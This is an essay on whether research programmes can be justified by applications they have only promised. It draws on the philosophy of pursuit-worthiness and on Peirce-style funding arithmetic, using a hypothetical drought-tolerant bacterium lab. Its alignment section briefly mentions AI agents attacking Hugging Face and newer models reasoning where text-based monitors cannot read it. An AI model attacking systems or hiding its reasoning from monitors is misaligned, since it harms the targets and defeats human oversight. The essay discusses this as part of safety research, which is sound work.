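# Can a research programme be justified by applications it has only promised?

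## What does it mean to defend research by uses it does not yet have?

Deferred justification means defending present research by a usefulness that its supporters expect to show or argue for later. People rely on it wherever results take a long time to reach anyone outside the field, as in pure mathematics, basic biology and some AI safety research. They usually defend a research programme, which is a sustained line of work with shared core ideas, methods and questions. The application they promise is the use of a result for a purpose outside the programme that produced it.

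In 1981 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend wrote that refusing to pursue an idea until someone guarantees that it will perform is "putting the cart before the horse", because only the research itself could supply the guarantee. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a short introduction to the philosophy of choosing research, sets this out as a dilemma. Whether a theory deserves work depends on how well it will do, which nobody can find out without working on it. So a scientist seems to act on mere hope in taking the theory up and on superstition in turning it down. Fischer thinks the dilemma is only apparent, since there can be evidence of promise that falls well short of a guarantee.

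In *A review of Laudan's Progress and its Problems* (2012, a later online edition of the essay), Feyerabend summarises a model proposed by Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science. In Feyerabend's summary, scientists compare theories by how well they solve problems and choose the one that does best. This puts a new theory at a disadvantage, because it has not had a chance to solve any problems.

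A promise of use makes the difficulty worse, because the theory has to work out and then somebody has to find a use for it, and neither can be guaranteed beforehand. It is therefore unreasonable to demand proof of usefulness before the work starts. But this reasoning protects every proposal equally, including the bad ones. The designers of a perpetual motion machine can also reply that nobody will know until they try. Feyerabend's point removes one objection to a research programme but gives no reason to prefer that programme to another.

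### Four ways of making the promise

A hypothetical laboratory studies a soil bacterium that can survive for years without water. Its director could defend the same experiments in four different ways.

She could name an application and a route to it. The bacterium makes a protein that shields its cells as they dry out. The laboratory, she might say, will isolate the protein within two years, mix it with a measles vaccine in the third, and pass the recipe to a manufacturer if the vaccine then survives a month without refrigeration. Funders call such a chain of steps from research to benefit a theory of change. This promise is the easiest to prove wrong, because it fails as soon as one step fails and the laboratory has no substitute for it. The protein might ruin the vaccine, for example, years before anyone expected a product. The promise also fails if every experiment succeeds but the manufacturer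 already has a cheaper method.

The director could promise that this work will one day give farmers crops that survive drought, without saying how. An outsider then has no intermediate step to check. The promise fails if somebody shows that it can't be kept, if plant breeders produce the crops by ordinary selection without drawing on the work on the bacterium, or if the director sets a deadline and misses it. If she sets no deadline, the absence of such crops in any particular year is very weak evidence against the promise.

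The director could stop citing particular applications and argue that understanding how cells survive drying is basic knowledge about life, and that basic knowledge tends to turn out useful. No single disappointment refutes this, because she never specified which use or when. The evidence against it has to come from comparable past programmes. If few of them led to any use, the general claim fails for programmes of that kind, and she needs some reason to think her laboratory is an exception. The argument can also fail earlier, because it depends on the laboratory gaining the understanding in the first place. If ten years of experiments produce no better explanation of how the bacterium survives, the promise has failed, however useful knowledge may be in general.

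Or she could ask funders to trust the group's judgement again because the same people once found an enzyme that is now used in washing powder. This argument is more about the researchers than the bacterium, and it can be undermined without an experiment. Perhaps the enzyme was a visitor's idea, or the group found it by accident, or the director left out nine other projects that went nowhere. The argument can also weaken gradually if the group's new projects keep failing. One failure would lower a sensible funder's trust only somewhat, since good judges of research also back projects that fail.

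I think a promise of future uses can be vague without being dishonest, so ranking such promises by how specific they are would not show which ones are dishonest.

A vague promise is at least as likely to come true as a specific one, because if the protein ends up in vaccines, the research was also useful to someone. But little can count against a vague promise, so a funder learns little from checking it for three years, and much more from a specific promise that has held up under the same scrutiny.

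Real proposals mix the four, which can hide gaps in the argument. If a funder asks how the research would lead to drought-proof crops, for example, applicants who have no route to them may talk about the washing powder instead.

### Believing, working and paying

Even a good promise supports some decisions and not others. The most important distinction here is in Laudan's book. In what he called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they choose which theory to work on, without having to treat it as established. According to Laudan, they often pursue theories that are "less worthy of belief" than the rivals.

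An idea can be worth pursuing before it deserves acceptance, and it can deserve acceptance but leave little to pursue. Fischer gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Their idea was worth pursuing because it suggested plenty of new research, even though most of the evidence at the time still favoured excess acid. Fischer also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Thomas Nickles between David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, and Watson and Crick's structure of DNA. Both solved long-standing problems and deserved acceptance, but Hilbert's work more or less ended its research programme, while the structure of DNA opened a new field.

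A promised application bears on whether a theory is worth pursuing, not on whether it is true. That a protein might one day keep vaccines stable, for example, is no evidence that the laboratory has correctly explained how the protein works. Enthusiasm for a programme easily blurs this distinction, and philosophers have blurred it too. Thomas Kuhn wrote that the first supporters of a new paradigm must have "faith" that it will succeed. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, argue that Kuhn failed to separate the conviction that a theory is the best available from the conviction that it is the best one for a given scientist to investigate. They add that he neglected a third conviction, that a theory is worth somebody's effort, though perhaps not one's own.

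A funder needs this last conviction, though it doesn't have to believe the theory or do the work. Paying for research is still a separate decision from working on it, and a formula helps to show why. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, proposes that it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X helps to achieve a set of goals Z. These have to be goals that Y can sensibly be said to have, or the formula gives Y no reason to act. Drought-proof crops give an agriculture ministry a reason to fund a laboratory, but they may be no reason for a young biologist, who might happily join it to learn a new microscopy technique.

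The funder also faces two complications that a single researcher can mostly ignore. First, it cannot mark a project down as unlikely to get money when its own decision determines whether the project gets it, so it has to ask how promising the work would be if funded. Second, it has to choose between combinations of projects. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder whose budget would cover either one expensive project, among the most promising on the list, or two cheaper ones, of which one is also among the most promising and the other is merely good. The cheaper pair may be the better choice, so the funder can be right to turn down the expensive project even if its researcher is right that it is as promising as any other.

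### When the judgement is made, and what counts as value

Fischer distinguishes ex ante assessment, which estimates a project's value before it is carried out, from post hoc assessment, which evaluates it once the results are in. Deciding what to do next requires ex ante assessment. Post hoc assessments can inform it, because past results are evidence about future ones, but the two can differ about the same project without either being mistaken. For example, a sensible bet can lose, and buying a lottery ticket is a poor investment even if the ticket later wins.

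Suppose the drying protein ruins every vaccine, and a cosmetics firm then uses it in a face cream. The research was useful, but the director's argument about vaccines was still wrong. If she had argued only that understanding proves useful, the face cream would support her argument. So it matters what she promised at the time. A list of useful discoveries that doesn't record what people expected of them can't show whether those expectations were reasonable.

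The other distinction is between epistemic and practical value. Research has epistemic value when it produces more or better knowledge, and practical value when it makes people healthier, richer, safer or otherwise better off. The two are not sharply separated. Fischer points out that basic work may be justified by answering theoretical questions in cancer research, and that the field as a whole exists because people want to cure cancer. Šešelja and colleagues hold that a responsible case for practical value also requires epistemic value, though epistemic value alone is not enough.

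That last point makes it harder to borrow from the philosophy of science here, because philosophers who discuss a theory's promise mostly mean its promise of further science. Nickles, in a line that appears in *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), justifies choosing what to work on next by "what it promises for future innovation", and Fischer largely sets practical benefits aside. Defending a programme by its future uses therefore takes two arguments, one that it will produce good theory and another that the theory will lead to something useful.

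Research can be worthwhile without having a use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes an "artisanal" mathematician who values a theorem for its beauty and for the understanding it gives. Such a mathematician doesn't need to promise an application, but someone who asks for time, money or trust on the ground that the work will be useful has to defend that claim. If a critic then shows that the application is unlikely, the research may still be worthwhile, but showing that it is deep doesn't answer the criticism.

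### Alignment research and two of its branches

Levine contrasts the artisanal mathematician with a "civic" one, who asks which theorems would most help people outside mathematics and might therefore turn to AI safety. Much of the work in that field is defended by uses it does not yet have.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their designers or users intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which funds such work, describes the field as including efforts to avoid harmful side effects and keep AI systems under human control. The work ranges from experiments on commercial models to pure mathematics.

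Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical branch, asks what agency, reasoning and goals are, in the hope of defining them precisely enough to prove things about them. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which did the same for the limits of computing. Levine also uses an everyday example to explain why the definitions are needed. A delivery drone with a friendly goal and a faulty map may set its pizza down in traffic, so checking that a machine is safe requires some way of measuring both its goals and its beliefs.

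Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, and the engineers who build it often cannot tell how it reaches an answer. Some researchers hope for a complete account of the mechanism. Others use lighter tools on problems that exist now, such as detecting hidden goals, an approach the survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes under *Pragmatic interpretability*.

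Much of this research is directed at machines that nobody has built, partly because methods may stop working as AI systems improve. UK AISI gives this as a reason for its grants, and Levine gives an example. In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents had reasoned in readable text. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so a monitoring method that depends on the text could be useful this year and much less useful later.

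The other part is about timing. Some researchers want to know that a very capable system will be safe before anyone trains it, since finding out afterwards may be too late. Sequent, a nonprofit research organisation since renamed Resolution, argued at its launch that the experimental programmes at AI companies were unlikely to give such confidence about superintelligence. It proposed a set of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". It had an obvious interest in stressing the gap, as it was asking people to help fill it, but the reasoning does not depend on who offers it. If the research is meant to make a future kind of system safe, it cannot be decisively tested until such a system exists, so Feyerabend's difficulty is unusually severe here.

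Present systems do offer partial tests. Hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, so a theory of what agents are can already be checked against real cases. It is unclear how far success on today's agents would carry over to later ones. Researchers in agent foundations also disagree about what success would look like. *Our research agenda*, which sets out one such programme, lists among its "bets" that the mathematics will apply in practice to the AI systems society builds, and concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria. An outsider therefore cannot be sure what would count as failure, even when only understanding has been promised.

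## Can it be rational to pursue research before it has proved useful?

Feyerabend complained that nobody can find out how well a theory will do without working on it. In 1989 the philosophers Rachel and Larry Laudan described a harder difficulty, the problem of innovation. Good scientists demand a lot of evidence before they accept a theory. A new theory has faced fewer tests than its established rival, and its supporters have worked out fewer of its details, so by those standards it is nearly always worse. Anyone who works on it seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if nobody worked on new theories, there would be none to accept.

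Fischer notes that investors and poker players also make decisions under uncertainty. Scientists who take up a new theory make a choice that looks less rational, because they pass over a better-supported theory that they could have worked on instead. Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists left such choices to historians and psychologists, and thought philosophers should ask only whether scientists have good grounds for the theories they eventually accept. Answering that question doesn't help funders, who have to decide what to support long before a theory is accepted.

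Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is a better start, but it isn't enough. If pursuit only required less of the same evidence than acceptance does, the established theory would still rank higher. Fischer concludes that pursuit needs its own criteria, which can favour a theory that nobody should accept yet over the established one.

Scientists do seem to make judgements of this kind. Lichtenstein (2021) argues in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that many disputes that appear to be about which theory is better now are really about which will be better later, or which addresses the more important questions. Fischer uses Lichtenstein's example of Copernicus, who had no complete system to rival Ptolemy's. Copernicus judged that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemaic astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by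 starting from a different idea.

The hardest test for any criterion of pursuit is an idea with no record. Suppose a biologist joins the laboratory that studies the drought-proof bacterium and suggests that it survives drying because the liquid inside its cells hardens into a kind of glass. Nobody has worked on this idea, and her colleagues have a better-supported explanation. What reason could she give for spending a year on her idea?

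### Kuhn's faith and Haufe's reply

Kuhn thought there might be no good reason to give for pursuing research before it has proved useful. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he wrote that people who take up a new paradigm (roughly, the model achievement and methods that guide research in a field) early must often do so "in defiance of the evidence provided by problem-solving". They trust it to deal with many large problems, knowing only that the old paradigm has failed with a few. Sometimes they rely only on a sense of beauty that they can't put into words, and Kuhn admitted that people who switch paradigms for that reason alone are often wrong.

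Šešelja and Straßer find two stages in these passages. A few supporters first act on a feeling that the idea is on the right track. If they develop it far enough, they can produce arguments and start to persuade other people. On this reading, Kuhn's account requires faith only at the beginning, so he concedes less than he seems to. But the biologist with the glass idea is still at the beginning and would have to rely on faith.

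In 1977 Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria that scientists can use even in the earliest stages of choosing a theory. He thought of them as values, which two people can share and still apply differently.

In *Fruitfulness* (2024), Chris Haufe asks what could justify confidence in the future of a paradigm that has not solved problems when its rival already has. He calls this the puzzle of promise. According to Schindler and Duerr's review, *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness* (2025), he objects that Kuhn's only ground for the five criteria is that scientists reward one another for meeting them, so hilariousness would be just as good a criterion if they rewarded funny theories instead. The reviewers think this misreads Kuhn, who didn't reduce the criteria to social rewards.

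Haufe's own answer is that a new paradigm offers a way of setting up problems so that people can solve them. For example, Newton's treatment of elliptical orbits also works for orbits shaped like any other conic section, so solving one problem showed how to solve a family of them. Haufe also discusses seventeenth-century mathematicians who took up techniques that would not be acceptable until the calculus was complete. They did so because even a limited result could show them a method worth trying on other problems. In his view, such a result warrants using the method, which is different from warranting belief in a theory.

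Haufe's account explains a good deal about how ideas spread, but Schindler and Duerr point out that he says little about what makes a problem solvable. He also largely leaves the community of practitioners to decide which analogies are apt. A funder who wants an independent check would then have to ask the people applying for the money. The reviewers add that new paradigms usually arrive with impressive successes, which give scientists ordinary inductive grounds for expecting more. That seems true of Newton's *Principia*, but the glass idea has no successes yet.

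### Criteria that need a history

Larry Laudan proposed a more measurable criterion in 1977. He argued that scientists should decide whether to accept a theory by the significant problems it has solved in total, and whether to pursue it by how fast it is solving new ones, which he called its rate of progress.

Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory. For a century, chemists had explained many reactions by "elective affinities", the supposed preferences of some elements for bonding with others. Atomism had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios and multiples of them. This gave chemists plenty to do, because they could work out relative atomic weights from the weights of the elements in each compound. By Laudan's criterion, it was rational to work on atoms even while affinities remained the more acceptable theory. Fischer finds this plausible up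 to a point, since a fast-moving field tends to generate new questions, some of which will be easy to answer.

The glass idea has no rate of progress, not even a slow one, because nobody has spent any time on it. Laudan's criterion could give a second scientist a reason to join the biologist once she has some results, but it can't give her a reason to begin. It presupposes that somebody has already pursued the idea on some other ground. (Imre Lakatos's better-known test, whether a programme is progressing or degenerating, needs a history too.)

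Even when a programme has a history, its rate of progress can mislead. The rate depends partly on how many people are working on the problem. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) shows this with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists worked on it intensively for about a decade after 1915, then mostly neglected it until the mid-1950s, when it revived with great success. Judged by its rate of progress during the quiet decades, it was not worth pursuing. The result also depends on the period chosen, and Laudan gives no rule for choosing it. Particle physics looks slow if the count starts after 2012, but very successful if it starts in 1900. People who disagree about a programme will probably also disagree about which of its problems are worth counting.

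A deeper problem with the criterion is that a past rate is a reason for future work only if the rate will continue, which is what a funder wants to find out.

In 1976 Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility from its untested fertility. A theory has proven fertility if it has already opened up new areas and coped with anomalies, and McMullin counted this as evidence that the theory is true. Untested fertility is the theory's potential for further development, such as solving outstanding problems or unifying areas that had seemed unrelated. He observed that a theory with a lot of untested fertility is likely to be poorly supported, because so much of it is still only suggestion.

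So an idea with no record can have plenty of untested fertility, but Fischer objects that McMullin never specifies what this potential consists in or how anyone could detect it. If the biologist tells a funder that her idea is promising because it has untested fertility, she has only repeated her claim in other words.

### Analogies and experiments

In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt came closer to saying what to look for. She still counted a theory's past work, which can show that its concepts can be refined and can absorb ideas from other fields, and that the theory can solve more problems, more accurately, without ad hoc additions. But she also listed "formal" indices, which are features a theory has now, whatever its past. The most important are analogies and experimental strategies.

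Ernest Rutherford compared the atom with the solar system. The Sun is much heavier than the planets and very far from them relative to their size, so he could predict that small, light electrons revolve around a heavy and distant nucleus. Whitt names four conditions that make an analogy of this kind useful for research:

- Scientists understand the familiar side of the comparison well, as Rutherford understood the motion of planets.
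- They have good evidence for what they believe about it. The theory of gravitation was already well established.
- They can match the parts precisely, here the Sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons.
- They don't yet know how far the similarity goes, so there is something left to find out. Once they have found it out, the analogy no longer indicates promise.

None of this requires a track record. The biologist could compare her dried cell with a boiled sweet, which is a glass made of sugar. Food scientists understand how syrup sets. She can match the syrup with the sugars in the cell, and the temperature at which sweets soften with the temperature at which the cells should begin to die. If she compared the cell with a hibernating bear, she would have more trouble saying what in the cell corresponds to the heartbeat. Whitt's conditions can therefore rule out some analogies,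 which matters because analogies are easy to think of.

An analogy can be worth following even if it turns out to be wrong. Physicists no longer think that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, but Rutherford's successors learned from the comparison which quantities to investigate. Will Fleisher argues more generally that the benefits of an analogy don't depend on the truth of the theory, because the analogy suggests tests that may come out either way. Rune Nyrup adds that an analogy saves effort, since researchers can transfer a way of building models that they already understand.

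Experimental strategies also help new ideas. Dalton assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, which let him calculate atomic weights from his measurements. Whitt thinks a strategy is more promising if varied evidence supports its assumptions, or if scientists have a powerful new instrument to apply. For example, the biologist might have a device that detects the temperature at which a glass softens. She could dry some cells, warm them past that temperature and see whether they die.

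Analogies and available experiments partly fill the gap that Laudan's criterion leaves. They give the first person to pursue an idea something definite to do and some reason to think the result will be informative. It is less clear how much work they justify. A good analogy and an available instrument may justify a month of work but not ten years, and Fischer thinks that indices like these are too abstract to decide between rival projects.

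### Are these reasons about knowledge?

A scientist might choose a project for a better salary, but only reasons that serve the search for knowledge can solve the problem of innovation. In a 2014 paper that Fischer discusses, Šešelja and Straßer tried to provide such reasons by borrowing from coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with others. They argued that a theory deserves acceptance for its actual coherence and pursuit for its potential coherence. Similarly, a painter's first sketch is less realistic than a finished landscape, but it may already show that the painting could become at least as realistic.

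Coherence here includes consistency, explanatory power and the density of logical connections between claims. Šešelja and Erik Weber had applied similar tests to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the early twentieth century, its single claim that the continents had drifted apart could potentially explain why fossils on different continents resemble one another and why some coastlines match. The theory was also connected with physics and seismology.

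The biologist's idea has some of this potential too. If glass protects the cells, that would explain why damp air kills them and connect her work with the physics of materials. But potential coherence can mislead when the ideas supporting each other all lack independent evidence. Fischer's example is supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard theory of particles, and naturalness, the principle that a theory's parameters should not need very fine tuning. Each made the other look more attractive, while experiments kept failing to confirm supersymmetry.

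Šešelja and Straßer also required a promising theory to have a "programmatic character", meaning a framework that lets researchers carry on despite its present problems and work towards solving them. Coherentism has no equivalent requirement, so it is unclear whether programmatic character counts as a reason to do with knowledge. Fleisher answers that a reason can promote successful inquiry without being evidence for anything. He calls such reasons inquisitive, but he has to rule out some odd ones. In his example, a scientist joins the laboratory nearer the sandwich shop because she works better when she eats sandwiches. The sandwiches would help her find things out, but Fleisher dismisses them as too weak a consideration to include.

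Fischer accepts this but notes that it would make catering a proper reason for choosing one laboratory over another if a lack of food on campus seriously slowed research, although catering still wouldn't make the theory studied there more promising.

The same reasoning applies to a promised application. Suppose the director's talk of drought-proof crops brings in enough money to run the laboratory for ten years. The promise would greatly help inquiry, but a false promise would help just as much if the funder believed it. Showing that a promise advances science therefore does not justify the promise itself.

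### Who weighs the reasons?

Duerr and Fischer combine these criteria in what they call the virtue-economic account. It starts from Charles Sanders Peirce's complaint that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while testing any one of them takes time, energy and money. Scientists therefore have to compare what they might gain from an idea with the resources needed to pursue it.

For Duerr and Fischer, the gains from pursuing an idea are theories with the usual theoretical virtues, such as fitting the evidence, explaining a lot, unifying different phenomena and being consistent. At the stage of pursuit, the prospect of these virtues is enough. They weigh these gains mainly against the mental effort required, and some virtues also indicate how much that will be. A mathematically simple idea is easier to work with, and one that fits established science lets researchers use results they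 already have.

The person who weighs all this should know the relevant science, care only about its goals and be impartial. Nobody fits that description perfectly, so Duerr and Fischer would give an evaluator's opinion more weight the closer she comes to it. She should also compare her ranking of the virtues with the theories she already considers exemplary, such as special relativity, and with her general views about science, and adjust all three until they agree. Two careful people may still reach different conclusions, which Duerr and Fischer regard as rational disagreement.

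This works for an idea with no record because it concerns the idea's prospects. But somebody has to estimate those prospects, and Duerr and Fischer accept that this means trusting the evaluator's scientific instincts. That still takes some of the faith Kuhn described, but faith in an evaluator is better than faith in an idea, since the evaluator can have a record when the idea has none. The evaluator can also be someone other than the researcher, which matters because a director whose salary depends on the answer is not impartial. By this standard, a funder should give her estimate less weight than that of an equally knowledgeable outsider.

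### What experiments add

Fischer's main complaint is that this literature concentrates on theories and neglects experiments. A theory's promise depends on whether anyone can test it. With present technology, testing theories about the energies at which gravity significantly affects particles would take a collider about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That makes these theories less attractive to work on, however elegant they are.

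Fischer therefore proposes virtues for experiments too. A promising experiment separates the signal from background noise, gives precise results, and needs few speculative assumptions between the observation and the conclusion. An apparatus that responds to many different conditions also helps, since it can pick up things nobody was looking for. In 1967 radio astronomers in Cambridge discovered pulsars partly because their recorders could follow unusually rapid changes. To limit costs, he favours experiments that are simple and build on existing equipment and skills.

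This helps with ideas that have no track record, because the experiment used to test them may have one. The biologist can check her device on ordinary sugar glass before she tries it on cells, so her confidence in the device doesn't depend on her theory. New tools can also change which ideas are worth pursuing without adding evidence for them. Fischer mentions AlphaFold, a deep-learning system that predicts the structures of proteins, which has made some research much cheaper and given biologists hypotheses to test.

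The most useful part of his account, at least for the problem of innovation, concerns experiments in which every foreseeable result would be valuable. In Newton's day most people thought that white light was uniform. Newton split a beam with a prism, let one part of the spectrum at a time through a hole to a second prism, and noted where it landed on a screen. If white light were uniform, the position would not depend on which part he let through. It did, so white light is a mixture. If it hadn't, he would have learned that the prevailing view was right. A scientist can have a good reason to do such an experiment without believing the new theory or even thinking it probable.

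Fischer admits that such clean cases are rare. Most experiments rest on extra assumptions that may be false, and some produce results that nobody had listed as possible. Scientists can also misjudge what a result is worth. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were troubled by noise in their radio antenna that was radiation left over from the early universe. They thought it might have something to do with the pigeons living in the antenna.

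### From better knowledge to practical use

A reasonable answer to the problem of innovation is therefore that it can be rational to pursue an unproven idea if a good analogy, potential explanations and a feasible experiment make it likely that people will learn something from the work. But justifying research by a promised use also requires a second argument, and most of this literature covers only the first. Duerr and Fischer, for example, leave technological spin-offs to future work.

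The director of the laboratory promised more than knowledge when she said that a protein from the bacterium would keep measles vaccine stable without refrigeration. Her argument needs at least these premises:

1. If the laboratory studies the protein, it has a good chance of finding out how it protects drying cells. The philosophical accounts can support this, by way of analogies, potential coherence and promising experiments.
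2. The findings will include what a vaccine maker needs to know. The accounts give this only indirect support, because they count any gain in knowledge as a success, and the laboratory could learn a great deal about bacteria without learning anything about vaccines.
3. Somebody with the necessary money and skill will develop a vaccine from the findings. The accounts don't address this.
4. The vaccine will work in ordinary clinics as well as in the laboratory. A later trial could support this, but the promise of the theory can't.
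5. Manufacturers will produce it and health services will use it. This depends on prices, regulations and habits, which lie outside all of the accounts.
6. Without the research, nobody would have made an equally good vaccine at about the same time. The accounts don't address this either, although they do compare rival scientific ideas.
7. The benefit will be worth the cost, including whatever else the money could have paid for. Duerr and Fischer's framework has a place for such a comparison, but the gains and costs in their own account are intellectual ones.

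The conclusion is that the expected use justifies the research now. Even if a philosopher proved the first premise, the conclusion would not follow from it alone. The other premises need not be certain, but the director has to give some reason to believe them, and that reason will have to come from vaccine makers, doctors and economists as much as from biologists.

Scientific promise can even be a poor guide to practical promise. Experimenters get a clear signal by isolating what they study from outside influences, but a vaccine has to stay stable in a hot van on a bad road, where those influences are present. An experiment that is valuable whatever its result may still be valuable only to scientists. If the biologist finds that glass does not protect the cells, she has learned something but has not kept any vaccine stable.

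Some scientific virtues also matter for applications. Fischer cites work on biochemistry according to which a good experiment gives researchers fine control over causes. If researchers can switch the protective effect on and off at will in the laboratory, that is some evidence that a manufacturer could use it. This supports the second premise and perhaps part of the third.

A few philosophers count practical aims among the reasons to pursue research. For Lichtenstein, research is more worth pursuing if it addresses significant questions, even before it has answered any. Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa go further and argue that if a question has some valuable feature, some of the scientists able to work on it ought to do so. Their view can explain why researchers should have looked for vaccines during a pandemic. But a question's importance is not evidence that a particular laboratory will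 answer it, or that anyone will use the answer.

If the director claims only that understanding how cells survive drying will be useful somehow, she no longer has to defend the premises about vaccines. But her case then depends on how comparable programmes have turned out, and she can't learn that from an analogy between cells and sweets.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can make such forecasts far ahead. He looked at studies that compare reviewers' scores for proposals and manuscripts with later success, measured for example by citations or use in policy, and concludes that the scores have some predictive value for less than five years but not for longer. In what he calls "luxury science", research with no deadline set by practical or moral needs, he thinks all proposals are equally viable and choosing between them is a matter of taste.

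Fischer disagrees about the cause. He argues that basic research also has deadlines, because a field that stops for too long loses the people who know how to do it. He thinks success is easier to predict when research responds to a clearly stated need, since people can then define the project and check their progress in steps. If he is right, the director's narrow promise has an advantage that has little to do with how good her theory is. She can work out what to measure next from "measles vaccine that survives a month without refrigeration" but not from "useful somehow".

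## How can a promised application be weighed against its cost?

The director has promised her funder a measles vaccine that survives without refrigeration, and the funder can estimate its value. The vaccine would be worth a lot, but it may never exist, and the laboratory needs money now. Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that there were too many untested hypotheses, thought economics could help with decisions like this.

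In his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", Peirce asked how people with a fixed amount of money, time and energy can gain the most valuable knowledge. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests it may have been the first modern scientific work in economics. Peirce compared studies by dividing the usefulness of the next small improvement in knowledge by its cost, and he expected this ratio to fall as a study went on. His example was the chemist William Wollaston, who had made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them in Peirce's day.

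In *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online edition of a passage from his collected papers, Peirce gives a rule for dividing a budget. The funder should begin with the study that yields the most for the money and continue until further spending on it yields no more than starting a second study would. It should then fund both until a third would yield as much, and so on. Peirce adds that if two kinds of knowledge are useful only in combination, there is more reason to investigate both. This may apply to the director's work, since a theory of how the protein protects cells is little use to a vaccine maker without a method for mixing the protein into a vaccine.

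Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops Peirce's idea with decision theory, which ranks actions by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In his simplest model, a scientist who has not made up her mind about a hypothesis can end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Only the first two outcomes change anything, so the expected gain from pursuing the hypothesis is:

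P(true) × [chance of accepting it × gain − chance of rejecting it × loss] + P(false) × [chance of rejecting it × gain − chance of accepting it × loss]

A test can therefore be bad because it gives no answer or because it gives the wrong one. The model also explains why Peirce sometimes recommended testing an improbable hypothesis first. If the hypothesis is easy to refute, the scientist will probably learn something quickly.

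Low costs can justify research with modest prospects. In the late 1980s physicists looked for a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of about 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they considered the hypothesis refuted, but some continued the experiments. Nyrup, who takes the case from the historian Allan Franklin, explains that the equipment was already running, so they could cheaply improve the technique and check for other small departures from Newton's law.

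Nyrup leaves costs out of his basic model because he doubts that money and knowledge can be measured on one scale. This is less of a problem for a promised application, since people often compare the cost of a vaccine with its benefits. But his model covers only the value of knowledge, so the funder has to extend it to the steps between knowledge and application.

### Multiplying along the chain

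The usual way to value a promised application is:

expected net value = probability of step 1 × probability of step 2 × … × probability of the last step × value of the application − cost

The value should include only what the application adds beyond what others would have produced anyway. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

Suppose the vaccine would be worth 2,000 units, and the funder makes these estimates:

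- The laboratory has a 0.2 chance of finding a correct theory of how the protein works.
- If it does, somebody has a 0.3 chance of turning the theory into a method for stabilising vaccine.
- If there is a method, it has a 0.5 chance of being ready in time, before the need has passed.
- If it is ready in time, manufacturers and health services have a 0.5 chance of adopting it.

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the expected benefit is 0.015 × 2,000 = 30 units. Five years of research at 10 units a year costs 50 units. The expected net value is 30 − 50 = −20 units, so a funder that has to commit for all five years should say no.

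A funder can easily get the conditional probabilities wrong. Suppose manufacturers adopt only a tenth of the methods that inventors bring them, mainly because most don't work. A funder that used 0.1 for the last step would count the risk of a useless method twice, and would put the benefit at 6 instead of 30. The opposite mistake is to leave steps out. If the director mentioned only the theory and the vaccine, the benefit would seem to be 0.2 × 2,000 = 400.

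### Stopping early

The funder may not have to commit itself for five years. Suppose the first year's experiments show with certainty whether the theory will succeed, and work stops if it won't. The funder always pays 10 for that year. In the fifth of cases where the theory will succeed, it pays another 40 and expects 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 150 in return. The project is now worth

−10 + 0.2 × (150 − 40) = +12.

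Staged funding means paying for research in steps, each conditional on what the previous step showed. It makes the project worth funding, even though the vaccine is no more likely than before, because in four cases out of five the funder saves 40 units that it would otherwise have wasted.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose half of the theories that will eventually fail still pass the first-year test. The funder then pays for four useless years in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. This costs 0.4 × 40 = 16 on average, so the value falls from +12 to −4. If a share f of the failing theories pass, the value is 12 − 32f, which reaches zero when f = 12/32, or 37.5%. If they all pass, the value is −20, the same as with no test.

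A test can also stop a theory that would have succeeded. Each mistake of this kind loses an expected 110 units, so if the test wrongly stops a share g of the good theories, the value falls by a further 0.2 × 110 × g = 22g. A test that misjudges a fifth of the good theories and a fifth of the bad ones leaves 12 − 6.4 − 4.4 = 1.2 units. An early test can therefore make a distant promise worth funding, but only if the test is fairly reliable.

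The laboratory usually runs the test itself and wants to pass, which is a reason to agree beforehand which result would end the project. Otherwise the director can easily explain away a bad one. The problem is worse after a pass, because the director can then honestly argue for four more years of a project that the funder should never have begun. With the unreliable test that lets half the failures through, a third of the theories that pass are good, so continuing is worth 150/3 − 40 = +10, even though the whole project was worth −4 at the start.

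The project's value also depends on when the test is completed and which step it tests. If a perfect test of the theory gives its result at the end of year k, the project is worth 20 − 8k, which is +4 after two years and −4 after three. A perfect first-year test of whether manufacturers would adopt the method would leave the project worth 0, because adoption is more likely to succeed than the theory, so the test would stop fewer failures. But asking manufacturers may be much cheaper than a year of experiments. If it cost 1 unit and gave a reliable answer, asking them before the first-year test of the theory would raise the project's value from 12 to 20. However, their answers about a product that doesn't exist may not be very reliable.

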